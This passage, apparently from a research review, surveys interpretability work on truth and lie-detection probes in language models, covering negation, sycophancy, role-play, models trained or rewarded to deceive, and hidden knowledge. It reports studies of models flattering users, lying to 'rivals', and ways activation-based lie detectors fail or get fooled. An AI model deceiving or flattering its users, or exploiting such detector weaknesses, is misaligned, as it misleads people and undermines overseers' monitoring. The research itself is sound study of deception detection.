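How badly the affirmative probe fails depends on the relative strength of the two axes. If the polarity axis has length $b$, a true negated statement scores $1 - b^2$. The probe labels negated statements backwards when $b$ is above 1, can't tell true ones from false ones when $b$ is exactly 1, and classifies them correctly when $b$ is smaller. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows this kind of transition across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity axis explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general axis about 10%. Variation is proportional to the square of length, so the polarity axis was roughly twice as long, as in the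 example. Probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each axis explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general axis dominated, and the affirmative probes also worked on negated statements.

So the two-dimensional pattern looks like a stage in the network's processing, and researchers can avoid the reversal by probing a later layer. This doesn't fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers and added negated examples to the training data. Their model was weaker than later ones, and it may never have formed a clean general axis.

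### One truth direction or several

A direction that passes the negation test may still fail on more complex statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tested probes on progressively harder statements. A probe trained on statements about single cities also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and", but not on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. One trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer, but not along the direction that worked for simpler statements.

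For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task did little better than chance under one prompt, with an AUROC of 0.59. The experiment didn't check whether the model could solve these problems, and a missing truth signal is a failing only if the model has worked out the answer.

The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. Different ways of asking gave directions very similar to each other. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore work poorly when the model is asked to judge a claim.

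In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on more varied material: statements true by definition, empirical facts, statements that followed by logic, statements true within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and descriptions of right or wrong conduct. Probes trained on any one of these groups worked well on the others.

The same truth probes did barely better than guessing on sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They compared these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer.

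That result is less damning if the model wasn't always lying when it switched answers. A model that reads "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley" has some reason to trust the user's answer over its own. If it changed what it takes to be true, a good truth probe should follow the change. The experiment can't distinguish this from a case where the model gave in while still registering its original answer as correct.

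A second failure involved statements that follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The researchers labelled the true statements here as lies because they violate what the user expects, although a true statement that the model takes to be true isn't a lie by the definition used so far. The labels are still useful because a probe that tracks literal truth should score near 0, while one that tracks what the user expects should score near 1. The actual scores were again around 0.55, which suggests a mixture of the two.

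Training a single probe on all the groups together, lies included, gave high accuracy everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of statement misses them. But a probe could also reach this accuracy by adding up unrelated signals. Suppose facts shift the activations along the first axis, to (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while sycophancy shifts them along the second, to (0, 1) for an honest answer and (0, −1) for a lie. A probe trained only on facts points along (1, 0) and gives every sycophancy case a score of 0. A probe trained on facts and sycophancy together points along (1, 1), the sum of the two directions, and classifies all four cases correctly.

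Ying and colleagues allow for this possibility. They repeatedly found the best joint direction, removed it from the activations and searched again. The first five directions were all at right angles to each other, and each did well on every group. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller sets of groups, they still found directions that worked for one group and were near chance on the rest. They call this a spectrum, running from general directions to specific ones, with many in between.

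They also found that the usual way of comparing directions is misleading. Two weight vectors can point in very different directions and still classify the same data almost identically, because activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposed. Weighting each axis by its variance gives

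$$\frac{100 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 3 \times (-3)}{100 \times 1^2 + 0.01 \times 3^2} \approx 0.998$$

so their scores on real data will be almost the same. In the experiments, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between groups, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Right angles between truth directions are therefore weak evidence of separate notions of truth. That includes the near-right angles found after adding "Is the following correct?", although for simple facts the probes there also transferred badly in some layers.

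Post-training seems to make a model's internal signal for sycophancy less like its signals for other kinds of truth. Probes trained on facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models. After post-training, it fell to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. This shift might help explain why assistants flatter more than base models do, but the experiment shows only that the shift and the increase in flattery happen together.

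### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Contrast-consistent search does without labels and looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" opposite truth values. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy its loss perfectly. Take any feature $h$ of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let the probe output

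$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the term that rewards decisiveness is 0 as well. The probe has a perfect loss and has learned to spot animals.

A defender can point out that the proof allows any probe, but the probe used in practice is linear and can use only what the activations contain. This rules out many features. For example, if a question mentions an animal, both the "Yes" and "No" versions mention it. If that shifts both vectors equally, the probe can't use it to push the two probabilities in opposite directions. To do that, it needs activations that encode a combination of the feature and the answer.

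Networks do encode such combinations, however. When Farquhar and colleagues added a random word to each film review, the method often found the word instead of the sentiment. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often found her opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann, by contrast, found nothing recognisable in LLaMA 30B. Their linear probes had near-perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004, but accuracies of only 53% to 56%.

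### Truth against its companions

Labels let researchers rule out that a signal tracks animals or random words, but it may still track what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know, and that most of those are also commonly believed.

Researchers can separate truth from a property that a signal may be tracking instead by building tests in which the two would produce opposite readings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for three such properties and then for role-play.

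- Likelihood: the prompt contains example questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then finds a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, and who may or may not say so.
- Instruction compliance: the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The right answer breaks the format, "(13)", and the wrong answer follows it, "[11]".

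For role-play, they had three models answer yes-or-no questions as 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They also asked the default assistant the same questions. Filtering left 8,916 answers. They count a statement as a lie, whatever character the model is playing, if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

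In the first version of the role-play test, the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and the false ones follow the character's, so a probe can pass by detecting which prompt was used. In the second version, both true and false answers follow the character's prompt, so a probe can't pass this way. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with each probe labelled by its training data. The last row is a new probe.

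| Training material | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, no chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
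| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The follow-up probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which also found that activation-based detectors get much worse on models trained to lie. Here the probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once the prompt no longer gave the answer away, so its high score on the first role-play test came partly from recognising prompts.

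Compliance lowered the probes' scores the most. Of the nine existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, eight scored below 0.5, and the ninth did well only because its scores tend to be reversed. The likely cause is the training data. In the second row, for example, the user asks the model to state a fact, and the probe learns from one true reply, which also follows the instruction, and one false reply. Some probes may also have reacted to the punctuation, since the right and wrong answers end in different brackets.

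The new probe's training data adds questions where the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, which makes the false reply both the compliant and the likely one. The researchers designed this data to separate likelihood and compliance from truth, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on role-play is better evidence that it tracks truth, because the training data included no flat-earther or physician roles. The probe always scored at least 0.90 on the two other models.

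The list of things that usually go with truth is probably incomplete. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three tests for them almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 on role-play with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues don't know what else caused the low score.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what happens when truth and something that usually goes with it agree on every training example. In a small game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial uses a new two-letter code for the answer, so that a probe can't just predict a letter.

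Suppose researchers train a truth probe on conversations with allies, where they know that the model behaves, and apply it to rivals. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe to detect one is the same calculation as training it to detect the other, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. Swapping the labels of the two groups turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so for any probe trained on allies

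$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}$$

A score near 0 for truth therefore means a score near 1 for the prescribed answer. This is the same problem as in the negation example, with allies in place of affirmative statements and rivals in place of negated ones. The remedy is also the same. Training on both kinds of trial, always labelled with the true bit, makes the two candidates differ. The results below are from the last layer, on rival trials that the probes weren't trained on.

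| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still find the bit in the Gemma model, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance doesn't establish that the information is gone, not that the same reversal caused earlier probe failures. The algebra determines how the two scores are related but not which will be high, and the Mistral row shows that the reversal doesn't always happen.

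In the models whose ally-trained probes reversed at the end of the network, the same kind of probe was often perfect at an earlier layer. A researcher who can't obtain labelled lies may therefore get better results by probing the middle layers, where the network perhaps hasn't yet turned the truth into the answer it will give.

The same game shows that comparing conditions can be misleading when each has its own probe. Jayabahu wrote 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to the same Llama model. Fitting a new ally-trained probe for each variant gave AUROCs from 0.08 to 1.00, as if some wordings had flipped the model's representation of truth. A single probe used for all 14 stayed between 0.875 and 1.00, so most of the apparent change came from differences between the probes. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same trials, although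 both were perfect on allies.

The probe behind the perfect scores in the last column may just be detecting a copy of the input, since the prompt contains the secret bit. It also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-trained probe, and it needed examples of lies labeled with the truth. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. For an instructed Gemma model, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned to deceive reliably in that version, so the most striking result still applies only to facts stated in the prompt.

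### Does a role change the signal?

If a model plays Charles Darwin and asserts that light travels through the ether, a truth probe could classify the claim as true, as Darwin would have believed, or as false, as modern physics holds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this for ten historical figures and five typical characters of past eras. They put the probe's readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, then looked at the readings for falsehoods that the character would have believed.

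After training on 300 answers in character, Llama-3.3-70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the readings for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Two other kinds of training had larger effects. In "character training", the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from its own reflections in that role. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers also tested whether each model would stand by a false claim when challenged, and whether it would use the claim in its reasoning when answering a later question.

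| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Shift in probe reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it used different claims. Its probe reading comes from falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, while its behaviour was measured on a wider mix of claims. Even so, character training (the middle row) made the model defend its claims about as firmly as emergent misalignment did but moved the probe reading less than half as much, which makes it harder to equate that reading with belief.

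After training on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43. The training had raised it by 0.05, so it was about 0.38 before, already well above the reading for the average falsehood. The probe may be partly sensitive to whether people once wrote such things, as they did when they wrote that the ether transmits light.

Von Klinski and colleagues object that the false statements appeared in the user's message, so the model might never have made them itself. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's own reply didn't change the results significantly. Another experiment appears to show the reverse. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar of the year 1500, and the probe readings for falsehoods believed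 at that time moved toward "true".

The two findings may be closer than their titles suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a role affects the signal. Under a persona prompt, the probe consistently scored the characters' false beliefs higher than other false statements on the same topics, though it didn't score them like true statements. The size of the effect depends on the comparison, and probably on the model, the prompt and the probe.

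### Does the network use the signal?

Ghosh then tested the fourth standard. The models accepted between 41% and 89% of the period's falsehoods when playing the scholar, and 3% to 6% otherwise. If the models use the truth direction to answer, removing it should return the acceptance rate to normal. Removing it reduced the effect of the role by between 0% and 13%. For a model whose acceptance rate rose from 5% to 65% in the role, even a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the rate at about 57%.

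The readings of a probe placed where the model is about to answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it found accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect on them. Evidently some other feature carries the role's influence to the answer, and the truth reading changes alongside it. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A network could also have spare copies of the signal that remain when one direction is removed, since Ying and colleagues found at least five directions that each separate true from false.

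Marks and Tegmark's interventions seem to contradict this, but Marks and Tegmark intervened only while models were labelling statements. They also added a direction, which shows only that the signal can change the answer. Removing it would show whether the answer normally depends on it.

Ying and colleagues tried steering on a task closer to ordinary use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was

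$$\log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered the log by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by 0.93. Both effects were small. They were largest where the model was already confident in the right answer and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one, so steering hardly ever corrected a mistake.

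The general direction may mix facts with sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction harmed factual answers even more. Another possible explanation, which Ying and colleagues also consider, is that general directions are only sums of specific ones, as in the example with (1, 1), and that the network uses the specific ones. Such a general direction could still be useful for monitoring a model but work poorly for changing it.

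Jayabahu's game gave a similar result. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, adding the direction from the probe trained on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In an instructed model, the direction from the more accurate truth probe had less influence on the model's answers than the direction from the ally-trained probe. When Jayabahu steered along each direction with varying strength on rival trials where the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the more accurate probe and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained one.

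### What a successful linear probe shows

All these tests start from a probe that works. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that such a probe doesn't show that the network has organised its activations around truth. If a network computes enough varied features of its input, a linear probe can combine them to recover almost any smooth property, even if the network's parameters are random.

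They showed this first in a simulation. A network with random parameters transformed inputs that each depended on two hidden numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, just as it did from a trained network.

To tell the two apart, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the prediction. They ask how much of the variation in the activations the hidden numbers can explain:

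$$R^2_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{\text{variance explained by the hidden numbers}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

In the random network this was about 0.2. In a trained network of the same kind it was 0.78, or 0.99 with a training penalty on large parameters, although forward prediction was perfect in both. The researchers also applied this and related tests to pretrained vision models, using images whose contents they controlled. Those models had more structure than a random network but were far from a simple linear map of the scene.

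They didn't test language models, and the argument applies only partly to truth. A random network contains no information about where Paris is, so no probe could use it to classify statements about cities that weren't in the probe's training data. Truth probes do classify statements about new cities, so the network must have learned the facts. A random network could still supply anything that follows from the text alone, such as whether a sentence contains "not" or which words it combines. Those features caused errors in several of the probes above.

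The reverse test would also be hard for truth to pass, because a network's activations have to encode the topic, grammar and style of a text too. Truth might explain only 1% of their variance and still have its own direction. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the result with the maximum possible, which for a single factor is the share of variance along the direction in which the activations vary most. Marks and Tegmark's plots are encouraging because true and false statements separated along the directions of greatest variance, which were found without any labels. But their statements were short, uniform and uncontroversial, and sentences in ordinary conversations differ in much more than truth.

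## How does a network store facts, and does it know more than it says?

A truth probe can classify statements about cities it wasn't trained on only if the network has learned where those cities are. But a network can store a fact without marking statements about it as true or false. For example, it could complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" but compute nothing that marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false when it reads that sentence. A network could also recognise "Canberra" as right when someone suggests it, yet write "Sydney" when asked. It would then have hidden knowledge, meaning correct information that researchers can recover from its activations but that its answers don't express.

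### The recall of one fact

No known part of a network holds a sentence like "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu". The parameters encode associations, and the network reconstructs the fact from them each time. Mor Geva and colleagues worked out the usual sequence in 2023, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of":

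1. The early layers enrich the vectors for the subject's name with information about Obama, most of which has nothing to do with his birthplace.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "of", where the model is about to answer.
3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "Honolulu" gets the highest score.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar route in two Gemma 2 models. Early attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) merge the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads pick out the relevant attributes and move them to the end of the prompt.

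Cheang and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of many prompts in Llama-3-8B. In early layers the vectors were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for prompts that the model completed correctly, because each vector now contained information about its prompt's subject.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find out where GPT models store facts, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer, "Seattle". In further noisy runs, they restored one saved activation at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the noisy run and 50% when one activation is restored,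 that activation has an effect of 40 percentage points.

The largest effects were at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where they came mostly from the MLPs, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs store facts. They could make a model complete text as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome by editing the parameters of just one of these MLPs.

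In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a fact. The strength of a layer's effect in tracing barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. One likely reason is that later layers use whatever earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so an edit can override a fact from many places along its route. Tracing gives evidence about that route but doesn't show where the fact is stored.

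### How a model registers that it has no answer

Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal sign of whether a network has anything to recall about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

They then analysed the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

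$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ and the constant vector $b$ are fixed after training, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given vector. Researchers can often guess what a direction represents from the texts where its strength isn't zero. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did.

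One direction responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both directions worked for all four kinds of entity. The best directions were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model.

Steering showed that these directions affect what the model does. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the smaller Gemma chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they changed the parameters so that no layer could write to this direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Steering required adding a vector about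 twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall by reducing later heads' attention to the name. Since the autoencoder was trained on the base model, the direction must have existed before the model learned to refuse. Post-training apparently connected it to refusal.

In March 2025, Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and it answers only when its "can't answer" features are inhibited. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch off the refusal. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model replies that it has no information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin played chess.

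The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Recognising Karpathy's name was enough to weaken the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his, so it gave the most plausible title it had. Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the network has learned a particular fact about the person. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a politician, none of which names the politician's first school.

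### Errors that look like recall

The Karpathy answer came from a real association, since he is well known for his work on image recognition. Cheang and colleagues studied how common such errors are and whether probes can detect them. In their main example, a model completes both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The network relies on the same link between Obama and Chicago for both answers, but they count only the first statement as correct.

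Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because the model had relied heavily on the subject. There were 1,406 of these. The other 7,381 errors were unassociated, meaning the model would have answered much the same way without the name.

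They then trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error. The first three rows are probes on internal signals, and the others use only the answer's probability and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. All scores are AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
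| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last-token vector | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This could explain some of the success of earlier truth probes. Researchers often made false statements by swapping in a random city or number, which the network is unlikely to associate with the subject. A probe could label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false because nothing in the network links Chicago and Canada.

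This conclusion is slightly too strong. An AUROC of 0.69 is weak but well above chance, while the answer's probability was useless for the same errors, so the activations contained some information beyond the model's confidence. The last-token probe also read only the final layer, although several other experiments found a stronger truth signal nearer the middle. Because the researchers used attention to define the two kinds of error, the attention results partly follow from the definition, and the results for the subject and last-token vectors are better evidence.

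Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were more common for famous subjects. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, the model was right 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. For the least popular group, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so they would see more of these associated errors, which are the hardest to detect.

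Associated errors are also hard to train away. After the researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts of that kind. It declined only 28% of prompts that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among prompts it had previously completed correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%. If the network's activations hardly differ between a right answer and an associated error, it has little basis for learning to refuse one and not the other.

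### Ranking answers the model doesn't give

A network may contain the right answer even when it gives a wrong one, and a single reply isn't enough to tell. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a model ranks many possible answers to one question. Given some method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

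This measure is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks answers better than every score based on its outputs.

The researchers compared three output scores with one internal score. The output scores were the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

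In a real example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
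| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually write "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers highest, so by the definition Gemma knows this fact perfectly. Yet the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it would reject all six answers if it had to label each one true or false. The activations contain enough information to choose the best answer without clearly marking it as true.

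The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Each question has one right answer that is hard to guess. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model grade them. They trained the probe on different people, products and works, so that it couldn't have learned the facts from its own training data.

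The probe ranked answers better than the best output score did for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%. If an output score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters as the other models.

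For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. Wrong answers can be so much likelier than the right one that drawing more samples is no practical help.

The probe's training might have distorted this result. Its right examples were the model's most likely answers, while its wrong ones came from more random sampling, so it could have learned to score typical answers higher. That would lower the score of an answer the model never writes, which makes the 9% more convincing. However, the added answers came from a database, and their wording could have made them stand out from the samples.

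The practical benefit was smaller than the gap suggests. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% when the right answer was always on the list. A perfect judge choosing from the sampled answers alone would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often missed right answers that the models had produced. The models may have produced some of those by chance.

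### How much the outputs already reveal

Whether knowledge counts as hidden depends on how well researchers question the model. *Inside-Out* requires a probe to beat every possible score based on the model's outputs, but an experiment can test only a few scores and a few probes. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the 40% reported.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of output score matters. In the first version, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then chose whichever answer to a new multiple-choice question lay furthest along it. Gemma-2-2B got 66.5% of a set of science questions right this way, compared with 44.4% when they chose the answer whose text had the highest probability, adjusted for length. They concluded that the model's internal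 representation contains more information about correctness than its behaviour uses.

The revised version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers 12 models instead of five and compares the direction with the models' best results when they answer with a letter. On tests of knowledge, the direction did worse in all 36 comparisons. So its original advantage came largely from a weak way of reading the output. That method used the probability of each answer's text, which depends on wording as well as content. When a model answers with a letter, the prompt lists all the options together, so the model can compare them directly.

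None of the output scores in *Inside-Out* puts the candidate answers side by side either. P(True) came closest to the probe and is the main reason Llama's gap was so small. A better question might close more of the gap for Gemma and Mistral, but it couldn't fully explain the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, because a model can't choose an answer that isn't on the list. In those cases, the model fails to produce an answer it can recognise, whether a probe or a well-designed question reveals that recognition.

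The exception in the revised paper was TruthfulQA, the test built from popular misconceptions. It would be important if activations separated misconceptions from the truth better than outputs do, but a direction found from TruthfulQA's own questions may reflect how the test words its true answers. In the first version, such a direction gained 38 to 45 points on TruthfulQA in three small models, while one from science questions gained only 5 to 13. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, likewise found that internal signs of error carry over only between tasks that need the same skill.

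Probes may also just be measuring the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's error on each next token of a text. In GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual error. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector lowered the correlation to 0.29, and also controlling for how widely the model spread its probability lowered it to 0.21. Across 14 models, the first two controls together removed 60% of the signal on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

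This 60% doesn't apply directly to truth probes, because a model can fail to predict the next word of an encyclopedia article without stating a falsehood. Many other words could also have been true. Still, the experiment is a good reason to account for the model's confidence before claiming that a probe has found something hidden. When allowed to flag 20% of the answers, a probe with no special training for questions did catch about one in eight of the errors that confidence missed.

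What remained after the correction varied a lot between models. It nearly vanished in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but not in a Llama model with 1 billion or in Mistral 7B. Some models lost it during training even as their predictions improved. The contrast between Mistral and the larger Llama models fits *Inside-Out*, which found that Mistral's gap was more than three times Llama's. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the experiments measured different things, but some models may express more of what they compute than others do.

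### Can another model tell just as well?

If a model has special access to what it knows, its own activations should be a better guide than another model's to whether it will answer correctly. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran questions through one model, without answers, and trained a probe on the activations at each question's last token to predict whether that model or one of the others would answer correctly.

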